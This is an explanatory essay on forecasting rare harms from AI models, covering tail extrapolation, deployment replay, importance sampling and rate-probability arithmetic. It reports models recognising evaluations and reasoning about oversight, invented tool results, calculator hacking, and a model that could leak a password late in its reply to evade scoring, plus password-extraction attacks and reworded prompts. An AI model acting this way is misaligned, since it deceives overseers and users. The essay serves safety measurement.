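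An analyst can add up the same probabilities to get an expected total. In this example, 10 million queries would produce about 13 harms, about 12 of which would come from the riskiest one in 1,000 queries. A forecast based on the average elicitation probability of the 1,000 test queries would typically have been fewer than two harms.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value above *x* is

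*S*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. For large *x* the inner term e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is close to *ε* when *ε* is tiny. So log *S*(*x*) is close to −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line.

An evaluator cannot tell from the theory which of the three types applies to her model, or how large a test must be before the approximation is good. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel type by suggesting that searching through more queries resembles training with more computation, which lowers a model's error along a similar curve. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but only experiments can show whether it holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the line bends for many familiar distributions, including the normal one. If scores rise faster than the line,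 the forecast is too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's word probabilities without collecting any answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk in deployments of up to 90,000 queries and aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000. Their baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

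The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better each time, but an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the baseline. If the forecast of aggregate risk is 1%, a typical miss would mean the true figure is 0.05% or 20%. The line also underestimated worst-query risk less often, 34% of the time against 72% for the baseline. Its error on worst-query risk fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests of 100 queries to 1.3 in tests of 1,000.

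A model can give the same harmful information in many different sentences, so in a smaller experiment the team searched answers for key terms instead of a particular sentence. This experiment needed at least a million answers, with at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. However, the elicitation probabilities were probably much higher in this experiment, since 100 answers seldom reveal a chance far below 1%.

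None of the deployments was more than about three orders of magnitude larger than its test. Jones and colleagues expect that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, which doubles the length of the extrapolation, so any bend in the line could cause a larger error.

### When the deployment contains something the test lacked

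In all of these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same pool. Even then, a test can miss a rare kind of query. To study this, Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which they told a language model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast is too low.

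Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real prompts. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They used its prompts marked as toxic to try to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

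If ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method can succeed from ordinary prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model further so that its highest scores lay closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about three on the toxic prompts. A model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, such as by revealing the password later in the reply, where the score doesn't register it. They checked 8,064 longer replies for this. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model in none.

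Deployment can also differ from the test because users adapt. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, and even a small change in wording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 innocuous rewordings of each request. For one hateful question to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated elicitation probability rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. A test that contained only the original wording would have made the question look harmless. People also find new uses for a model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) expects some failures to appear only once a model meets the full range of these uses.

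When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error grew about 4.5 times. Their training could correct for this because they had samples from the deployment. Before release, a developer has no such samples, but it does have a record of what users did with the previous model.

### Replaying real conversations

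OpenAI's deployment simulation uses such records. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. They fixed their forecasts for 20 behaviours before looking at the actual rates, although they improved the simulation after the model's release. Here are six of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 turns of conversation.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Earlier rate for GPT-5.2 |
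|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The last column also serves as a simple forecast that rates will not change. On the scoring rule the team chose in advance, the simulation beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. The simulation was more useful when rates did change. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation's forecast was closer for eight of them.

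The forecasts for all 20 behaviours add up to 1,222 incidents per 100,000 turns, and the actual total was 1,444, counting a turn twice if it showed two behaviours. The forecast total is only 15% too low, despite the large miss on calculator hacking, because common behaviours make up most of it and some errors cancel. The old rates add up to 1,206, which is nearly as close. So a fairly accurate total for everyday misbehaviour is weak evidence that the forecast for any one rare behaviour is accurate.

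The team also measured how much the change in users' questions had mattered. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own conversations, so the questions were the right ones and only the simulated environment could cause errors. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is good evidence that users' questions change slowly between two similar chatbots released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that it is weak evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

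Replay also reduces the chance that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of transcripts from conventional evaluations of scheming and 76% from those of cheating on tasks, but in 0.12% of real conversations. If this reasoning affects the model's behavior, such evaluations measure the harm rate under conditions that rarely occur in real use.

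Tool use is harder to replay because a command's result depends on files and websites that may have changed. For coding tasks, the team had another model simulate these results, with access to the original files and records of earlier commands. A model asked to tell the simulated transcripts from real ones did no better than chance.

Outside evaluators can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to long tasks with tools, which are largely absent from WildChat.

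Replay alone cannot measure very rare failures, so the evaluator could estimate elicitation probabilities for the replayed conversations and extrapolate from the highest. This requires a way to measure small probabilities with little compute.

### Making rare answers common

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by simple counting takes several million answers to a single query. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The evaluator collects answers from a modified model that misbehaves often, and gives each harmful answer a weight to correct for the modification:

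weight = probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all the answers is the estimate.

Suppose the original model can give two harmful answers, A with probability 0.002% and B with probability 0.008%, so the true total is 0.01%. If the modified model gives A 10% of the time and B 40%, both have a weight of 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 answers from the modified model are harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true total. With 1,000 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any harm.

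The method works badly if the modified model rarely misbehaves in the way the original model usually does. If it gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers, then 99% of batches of 1,000 contain no B, and the estimate is 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. The remaining 1% of batches give about 0.8%, which is 80 times the true value. As with the test of 1,000 queries at the start, the average over many batches is right, but nearly every batch gives an estimate that is too low.

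Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from simple counting but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

The team also used these estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability among unseen queries, and reported that the forecasts matched well. This was an easy test, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so the unseen set contained other wordings of the same requests. It was also only a little over twice the size of the test set.

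*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods against known rates. The researchers collected a billion short answers from a small language model and counted behaviours that a text search can detect, such as swearing. This gave 21 tasks with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then compared ways to build a modified model that shows a behaviour often but in the same forms as the original.

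No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the original model. The best of the low-compute methods, which choose or mix instructions written by another model, misjudged the rates by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Steering failed to produce the behaviour often enough in 9 of the 21 tasks. The most accurate method was to train the model on its own examples of the behaviour. At the largest budget, about four million model runs, its estimates were off by a factor of about four, and blending the trained model with the original reduced the error slightly. A lower-quality modified model needs more answers, and methods that had too few mostly underestimated the rate, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

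Simple counting would have done better with the same budget. Four million ordinary answers would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate its rate to within about 16%. Importance sampling is most valuable for behaviours far too rare to count. PosteriorBench doesn't include any, because Xun and colleagues had to count each behaviour to know its true rate.

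## How does a rate per period become a total?

An evaluator can use a harm rate to calculate both the expected number of events over a given horizon and the chance of at least one. For a rare harm over a short horizon, the two are almost equal, so people often use one in place of the other. Over longer horizons they can differ greatly, especially when the rate is uncertain.

### A known, constant rate

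Suppose an AI system causes serious accidents at a rate of *λ* per year, and the horizon is *T* years. Cut the horizon into *n* slices, each so short that it has room for one accident at most. Each slice then contains an accident with probability *λT*/*n*. The expected number of accidents is *n* times this. The chance that no slice contains an accident is (1 − *λT*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*λT*) as the slices get shorter. Therefore:

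- expected number of events = *λT*
- chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−*λT*)

This is the argument behind the rule of three, applied to slices of time instead of test conversations. Only the formula for the chance, not the one for the expected number, requires the accidents to be independent.

The chance of exactly *k* accidents is e^(−*λT*) (*λT*)^*k* / *k*!, which is the Poisson distribution. The US National Academies describe its use in testing military equipment, where *T* is the total time on test for all copies of a system. Ten copies that each run for one year therefore count the same as one copy that runs for ten years.

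A rate of 0.01 accidents a year gives an expected 0.1 accidents over ten years and a 9.5% chance of at least one. A rate of 0.2 a year gives two expected accidents and an 86% chance. The expected number is higher than the chance because it includes every accident in a decade with four, while the chance counts that decade only once. The two are close at the low rate because decades with more than one accident are rare.

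These figures change slightly if 1% and 20% are annual probabilities instead of rates. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% for the 1% probability and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% for the 20% probability. An annual probability of 20% corresponds to a rate of 0.223 per year, because some of the years with an accident have more than one. The expected number of accidents over ten years is therefore 2.23. It is 2 if the harm can occur only once a year, and 0.89 if it can occur only once ever.

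### Converting between rates and probabilities

If the rate is constant, an analyst can convert between the common ways of stating it. The logarithms here are natural.

- annual probability = 1 − e^(−annual rate)
- annual rate = −log(1 − annual probability)
- *n*-year probability = 1 − (1 − annual probability)ⁿ
- annual probability = 1 − (1 − *n*-year probability)^(1/*n*)

The table applies these formulas to four ten-year probabilities. The last column shows the common shortcut of dividing by ten.

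| Ten-year probability | Annual rate | Annual probability | Ten-year probability ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0105 | 1.05% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.069 | 6.7% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.23 | 20.6% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.46 | 36.9% | 9.9% |

The shortcut works for small probabilities but is badly wrong for large ones. It can never give an annual probability above 10%, however certain the harm is.

Health economists routinely make these conversions because they simulate patients moving between states such as healthy, ill and dead in fixed time steps, while clinical studies report results over other periods. *Rates and probabilities in economic modelling*, a guide for these analysts, notes that confusion persists despite earlier explanations, and that it is about more than definitions.

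The last conversion formula fails when something other than the harm can also end the exposure. Suppose that within two years of release, developers withdraw 40% of AI products after an accident, replace another 40% with a successor, and keep the remaining 20% in use. The formula converts each 40% into 22.5% a year, which adds up to 45% of products leaving use each year. At that rate, 30% would remain after two years, not 20%. The formula fails because a product that its developer replaces in the first year cannot have an accident in the second.

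The remedy is to convert the combined probability of leaving use, then split the resulting rate by cause. Products leave use at a rate of −log(0.2)/2 = 0.80 a year, and half of them leave because of an accident, so the accident rate is 0.40 a year. Converting the 40% alone gives 0.26, which is too low by more than a third. The formulas can become extremely complicated with four or more states, but Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, show how to break them into steps that fit in a spreadsheet.

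### When the rate is uncertain

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw. The model would cause 0.5 serious accidents a year with the flaw and none without it. The average rate, weighted by her probabilities, is 0.05 accidents a year, so the expected total over ten years is 0.5.

If she inserts the average rate into the formula for the chance of at least one accident, she gets 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%. This cannot be right, since the chance of an accident cannot exceed the 10% chance of a flaw. She should calculate the chance separately for each possible rate and then average:

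10% × (1 − e^(−5)) + 90% × 0 = 9.9%

| Horizon | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance if she inserts the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.004 | 0.41% | 0.42% |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 9.9% | 39% |
| 50 years | 2.5 | 10.0% | 92% |

The error follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that for a curve that bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. The chance of no accident, e^(−*λT*), is such a curve. Over ten years it is 1 without the flaw and 0.007 with it. The probability-weighted average of these is 0.90, but using the average rate gives 0.61. Using the average rate therefore overstates the chance of at least one accident whenever the rate is uncertain. The expected number of accidents, *λT*, is a straight line in *λ*, so the average rate gives the right answer.

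The opposite mistake is to read the 9.9% as the expected number of accidents. That would be too low by a factor of five, because if there are any accidents in the ten years, there will be about five on average.

The conversions in the previous section are also wrong when the rate is uncertain. The chance of an accident in the first year is 3.9%. Treating this as a constant annual probability gives a ten-year chance of 33%, more than three times the correct figure of 9.9%. Converting the 9.9% back into an annual probability gives 1.0%, about a quarter of the true chance in the first year.

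The size of the error depends on how far apart the possible rates are. In *Hazard and Survival*, Downey compares a patient whose yearly probability of getting worse is known with one who may belong to a lower-risk or a higher-risk group. The chance of going more than 20 years without getting worse is 67% for the first patient and 68% for the second, a difference an analyst could safely ignore. But in the flawed-model example, the corresponding chances over ten years are 61% and 90%.

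A published estimate of the risk of nuclear war has a wider spread of rates. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) starts from seven close calls in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991. He divides the number per year by the share of close calls that historians know about, then multiplies by the chance that a close call leads to a nuclear exchange. In the middle of three scenarios, central values of 50% for the share and 1.1% for the chance give a rate of 0.00376 nuclear exchanges a year. Both inputs are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for the chance of escalation runs from 0.1% to 12%.

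Alfano's distributions imply an average rate of about 0.0175 a year, nearly five times the central rate, because a few very high rates raise the average. Over a century under Cold War conditions, the chance of at least one exchange is 31% using the central rate, 83% using the average rate, and about 43% when the chance is averaged over all the possible rates. Alfano warns that the rates mostly reflect the assumed escalation probabilities, because there are too few incidents to provide much evidence. That warning applies to all three percentages, so the comparison mainly shows how much the calculation method can matter.

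Some risks hardly grow with the time horizon. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects base rates that might inform estimates of catastrophe from AI that surpasses humans, and gives many of them for both ten and fifty years. The average estimate of the chance that an AI incident kills eight billion people rises about fivefold, from 0.0144% over ten years to 0.0718% over fifty. The average for a major product defect is 2.29% at both horizons. Freitas-Groff explains that some risks make sense to measure per year and others per event, such as a product launch, where the product either has a defect or doesn't.

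The model with a possible flaw has features of both. Its chance of an accident grows almost in proportion to time over the first few months, then levels off over decades at 10%, the chance that the flaw exists.

### A continuous range of rates

An evaluator who believes that the rate could take any positive value can describe her belief with a Gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to *λ*^(*a*−1) e^(−*bλ*) and its mean is *a*/*b*. To find the chance of no event, she multiplies this density by e^(−*λT*) and adds up the result over all rates. The product has the shape of another Gamma density, with *b* + *T* in place of *b*, so only the ratio of the two densities' constants remains:

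chance of no event = (*b* / (*b* + *T*))^*a*

The National Academies use the same distribution for the failure rate of a system whose exposure they measure in miles. An evaluator could measure *T* in conversations instead, as long as *λ* is a rate per conversation.

The number of events follows a negative binomial distribution, which is the Poisson distribution averaged over the possible rates. If *M* = *aT*/*b* is the expected number, then

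- chance of exactly *k* events = [*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1) / *k*!] × (*b*/(*b* + *T*))^*a* × (*T*/(*b* + *T*))^*k*
- variance = *M* + *M*²/*a*

When *k* = 0, the bracket equals 1, which gives the formula for the probability of no event. In the variance, *M* comes from chance variation and *M*²/*a* comes from uncertainty about the rate. A small *a* means the rate is very uncertain.

The next table compares four beliefs about the rate, all with an average of 0.05 accidents a year. The expected number over ten years is 0.5 in every row.

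| Belief about the rate | Chance of at least one | Average number, if there are any | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05 | 39% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, *a* = 1, *b* = 20 | 33% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Gamma, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2 | 16% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% chance of 0.5, otherwise zero | 9.9% | 5.0 | 2.75 |

One accident every other decade and five accidents in one decade out of ten call for different preparations, such as different amounts of insurance.

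### Why a large deployment does not average the uncertainty out

As with the coin of unknown bias, uncertainty about the rate remains however long the series is. With a Gamma distribution, dividing the standard deviation of the number of events by its mean gives

relative spread = √(1/*M* + 1/*a*)

As the deployment grows, 1/*M* shrinks towards zero but 1/*a* stays the same, so adding conversations eventually hardly reduces the relative spread of the evaluator's forecast. Suppose *a* = 4, so that the standard deviation of her distribution for the rate is half its mean. The relative spread of her forecast is then 59% if she expects 10 harms, 50.1% if she expects 1,000, and 50.0% if she expects a million.

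An insurer of many different products has less relative uncertainty about its total, because high and low errors in estimating the products' rates partly cancel if they are independent. With 100 equally large products, each with its own rate, the relative spread from uncertainty about the rates falls from 50% to 5%. The errors don't cancel this way across conversations with one AI model, because the same model answers all of them. If its rate is twice as high as the evaluator thought, it is twice as high for every user. Products that run on the same underlying model may also share most of their estimation errors.

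Counting harms during the deployment can reduce this uncertainty. After 1,000 observed harms, the evaluator knows the past rate to within about 3%. But this count comes too late for a forecast made before release.

### What a quiet year shows

A period without accidents is also evidence. A model with the flaw gets through its first year without an accident with probability e^(−0.5) = 61%, and a model without the flaw always does. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw after one quiet year is

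10% × 0.61 / (10% × 0.61 + 90% × 1) = 6.3%

The average rate falls from 0.05 to 0.032 accidents a year. After five years without an accident, the chance of a flaw is 0.9% and the average rate is 0.0045 accidents a year.

This gives a second way to calculate the ten-year chance. The chance of an accident is 3.9% in the first year, 2.5% in the second if the first had no accident, and 0.05% in the tenth if the first nine had none. Multiplying the ten yearly chances of no accident gives 90.1%, so the chance of at least one accident is again 9.9%. A ten-year forecast that averages over the possible rates already includes the effect of future years without accidents, so an analyst shouldn't also lower the rate for later years.

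The expected number of accidents over ten years is still 0.5. After the first year, the average rate has either fallen to 0.032, if there was no accident, or risen to 0.5, because a single accident proves that the flaw exists. Weighted by their probabilities of 96.1% and 3.9%, these two rates average 0.05, as before.

Sozou (1998) used the same reasoning to explain how people value delayed rewards in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*. A reward may be lost while someone waits for it. If the risk of loss is a known constant rate *λ*, a person who cares only about expected value should multiply the reward's value by e^(−*λt*) for a delay of *t*. But in experiments, people behave as if the risk per unit of time falls with the delay. Sozou showed that uncertainty about a constant rate can produce this pattern, because a reward that has survived for a long time probably had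 a low rate of loss from the start.

In the special case of the Gamma formula where *a* = 1, the chance that the reward survives is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* = 1/*b* is the average rate. This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to such choices. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, decision-makers should weight each possible rate by the probability that it is the true one.

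People's stated beliefs follow a similar curve. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked 31 students how sure they were of receiving money promised after delays of one week to 25 years. A hyperbola fitted the answers better than an exponential curve. But the students' dislike of this uncertainty did not significantly correlate with how strongly they discounted delayed money, so Sozou's theory probably doesn't fully explain impatience, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic for accident rates.

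A Gamma distribution is updated by adding the number of events to *a* and the time observed to *b*, as *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* states for medical trials. A period with no events therefore raises only *b*, and the average rate after *t* years with no events is *a*/(*b* + *t*). The table shows how different evidence changes three beliefs with the same initial average of 0.05 a year.

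| Initial belief | Average rate after one quiet year | After ten quiet years | After one accident in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 0.5, otherwise zero | 0.032 | 0.0004 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| Gamma, *a* = 1, *b* = 20 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.095 |

After ten quiet years, the highest average is about 90 times the lowest. An evaluator who is confident in her initial rate learns little from a quiet year or an accident. If she thinks the model is either quite dangerous or almost harmless, even one accident should change her mind.

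A year with no recorded accidents is weaker evidence of safety if some accidents go unnoticed. If the developer would notice only half of them, a flawed model has a 78% chance of going a year without a recorded accident, and such a year lowers the chance of a flaw only to 8.0% instead of 6.3%. Records may also understate the danger of the worst harms. Alfano raises this problem about nuclear close calls, since nobody would be left to record them if the worst had ended in annihilation.

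### When use or the rate changes

In the examples so far, the true rate is constant and only the evaluator's knowledge of it changes. In a real deployment, the number of users changes, and developers may fix some problems and introduce others. If *λ*(*t*) is the rate at time *t*, the expected number of events is the area under its curve:

expected number = ∫ *λ*(*t*) d*t*

If the rate curve is known and events are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−*A*), where *A* is the area under the curve. If the rate is constant, *A* is the rate *λ* multiplied by the length of time *T*. In an example from a reliability course from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a rate of 0.1 faults an hour gives an expected 10 faults in 100 hours and 1,000 in 10,000 hours.

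Suppose a chatbot starts with 10 million conversations a day, or 3.65 billion a year, and its use doubles every year. One conversation in 10 billion causes a serious accident. Use after *t* years is 3.65 × 2^*t* billion conversations a year, so the total over three years is

3.65 billion × (2³ − 1) / log 2 = 36.9 billion conversations

This gives 3.7 expected accidents and a 97.5% chance of at least one. An evaluator would expect 1.1 accidents if she assumed that use would stay at its initial level, and 8.8 if she assumed that it was at its final level for all three years.

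Suppose the developer's fixes also lower the harm rate per conversation by 30% a year. Accidents per year then grow by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 annually, and the expected number over three years is 1.9. Multiplying total conversations by the harm rate averaged over the three years would give 2.3 accidents, about 20% too many, because use rises while the harm rate falls.

If the rate changes in steps, the area is a sum of rectangles. Alfano treats the Cold War and the period since 1991 as two such steps and assumes that the later rate is a fraction of the earlier one, 29% on average. With a central Cold War rate of 0.00376 a year, the 41 years of the Cold War contribute 0.154 and the 29 years to 2020 contribute 0.031. The sum of 0.185 implies a 17% chance of at least one exchange over the 70 years. If the rate had never fallen, the chance would be 23%.

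Jensen's inequality also applies to uncertainty about future use. If the chatbot's use is equally likely to double every year or stay flat, and the harm rate doesn't change, the expected number of accidents is the average of 3.7 and 1.1, or 2.4. The chance of at least one accident is the average of 97.5% and 66.5%, or 82%. Inserting 2.4 into the formula would overstate that chance as 91%.

### Withdrawal after the first harm

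A developer may promise to withdraw a system after its first serious accident. If it does so immediately, the number of accidents can only be zero or one, so the expected number equals the chance of at least one, 1 − e^(−*λT*).

How much harm withdrawal prevents depends on what the evaluator knows about the rate. If the rate is known to be 0.05 a year, withdrawal lowers the expected number of accidents over ten years from 0.5 to 0.39, a reduction of 21%. If the rate has a 10% chance of being 0.5 a year and is otherwise zero, the expected number falls from 0.5 to 0.099, a reduction of 80%. The reduction is larger in the uncertain case because most of the expected harm comes from repeated accidents with a flawed model, which withdrawal prevents.

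An analyst can also treat withdrawal as a limit on exposure. A flawed model would stay in use for an average of (1 − e^(−5))/0.5 = 1.99 years, and a sound one for the full ten. Multiplying 1.99 years by 0.5 accidents a year gives 0.99 accidents for a flawed model, and with a 10% chance of a flaw, the expected total is 0.099. Multiplying the average time in use across both kinds of model, 9.2 years, by their average rate, 0.05 accidents a year, gives 0.46, which is far too high because developers withdraw the more dangerous models sooner.

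Withdrawal is less effective if the developer is slow or misses accidents. With a delay of three months between the first accident and withdrawal, a flawed model causes another 0.125 accidents on average, and the expected number rises from 0.099 to about 0.11. Missed accidents do more damage. If the developer notices a share *s* of them, independently of one another, and withdraws the model after the first that it notices, the expected number for a known rate is

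(1 − e^(−*sλT*)) / *s*

If one in five accidents is noticed, a flawed model causes an average of 3.2 accidents over the ten years. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the expected number is 0.32. Withdrawal then prevents 37% of the expected harm, compared with 80% if every accident is noticed.

The developer will probably replace the withdrawn model, and the replacement may have the same flaw. If each replacement has a 50% chance of inheriting it, the expected number of accidents over ten years is 0.18, nearly twice the figure for a permanent withdrawal. The promise also limits only the number of accidents, not the severity of the first, so it offers little protection against a harm that is catastrophic the first time.

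Stopping at the first accident also makes the observed rate misleading. If the true rate is 0.5 a year, half of all first accidents occur within 1.4 years. In those cases, dividing one accident by the time it took gives a rate of at least 0.72 a year. An evaluator who starts with a Gamma distribution can use the same learning rule as before, adding one to *a* and the time in use to *b*, whether the developer planned to stop after the first accident or after a fixed time.

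## Which single number should stand for an uncertain rate?

An evaluator can describe her uncertainty about a harm rate with a distribution, but setting a budget or a safety threshold usually requires one number. The expected total depends on the distribution's mean, which for rare harms is often several times the median, because the rate could be far higher than her best guess but cannot fall below zero.

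### Mean against median

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a chatbot's harm rate lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that is between 0.1 and 100 harms a day. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 3.2 harms a day, but the expected number is about 29.

The total is proportional to the rate, so the expected total has to be calculated from the mean rate. A rate ten times the median would add 28 harms a day, while a rate a tenth of the median would remove fewer than 3, so the errors from using the median don't cancel out.

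A distribution that looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is called log-normal. If *q*5 and *q*95 are the ends of the 90% interval, then

- median = √(*q*5 × *q*95)
- *σ* = ln(*q*95/*q*5) / 3.29
- mean / median = e^(*σ*²/2)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the rate's logarithm. The middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of its centre, for a total width of 3.29.

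| *q*95 ÷ *q*5 | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 64th | 17% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 85th | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |

If the interval spans more than a factor of about 50,000, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile. This also happened with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior after a clean test.

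The last column is a good reason to be wary of the mean. In the chatbot example, about a quarter of the expected total comes from rates above 1 in 10,000, which together have a probability of only 0.3%. The evaluator probably never thought about those rates. They are in the distribution because she fitted a log-normal curve to her interval. If she has evidence against them, such as a test of 30,000 conversations that found no harms, she can drop them. The expected number then falls from 29 to 21 harms a day, while the median hardly changes. Using the median instead would avoid the problem, but it would ignore how bad the high rates would be.

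### When a decision needs only the mean

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Howard (1988) imagines a "definitive number", such as the bias of a coin, that you would adopt as the probability of an event if you knew it. If you are uncertain about this number, the probability of a single event is the mean of your distribution for that number, which is also Kaplan and Garrick's rule. Howard notes that some people had suggested the median instead, and says this is logically inconsistent. The mean is also the number to use for any decision that you have to make before learning more.

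Howard's example was the failure of nuclear power plants. Suppose all the plants in a group have the same unknown probability of failing this year, and there is a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. (These numbers are invented.) The median is 0.1% and the mean is 0.29%. If a failure would cost the owner of one plant $1 billion, the expected loss is $2.9 million. An owner who used the median would estimate the loss at $1 million and turn down insurance at $2 million, even though that price is below the expected loss.

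With two plants, the mean is no longer enough for every purpose. If the plants fail independently once the definitive number is known, the chance that both fail is the average of its square:

90% × 0.001² + 10% × 0.02² = 41 in a million

Squaring the mean gives only 8 in a million. An owner who relied on that figure, and whose reserves could cover one failure but not two, would underestimate the chance of bankruptcy by a factor of five. Howard shows more generally that the chance of *r* events in *n* trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ.

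If one plant fails, the group is probably the dangerous kind, and the second plant's probability of failure rises from 0.29% to 1.4%. The owner might then shut down the second plant, an option no one could have identified from the mean alone.

Repeated exposure therefore matters when two harms are more than twice as bad as one, or when people can act on what they learn from the first. It doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is still twice 0.29% if both plants keep running.

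Official guidance often tells analysts to display their uncertainty about probabilities anyway. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* objects that this often has zero value of information, meaning it could not improve the decision. If the owner of one plant must decide today whether to buy insurance, a range around the 0.29% would not change her choice. The range becomes useful if she can order an inspection first. Howard shows that even then, learning the definitive number is never worth more than learning whether the plant will fail.

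### The argument that means mislead

Bates takes the opposing view in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay about the chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. He argues that "means are misleading" when an analyst multiplies several probabilities and some could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The essay uses a six-step model from a 2021 report by Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if all six steps do. One step is that safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and another is that people fail to contain a misbehaving system. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, who gave a probability for each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. He pooled the answers for each step and multiplied the six results to get an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

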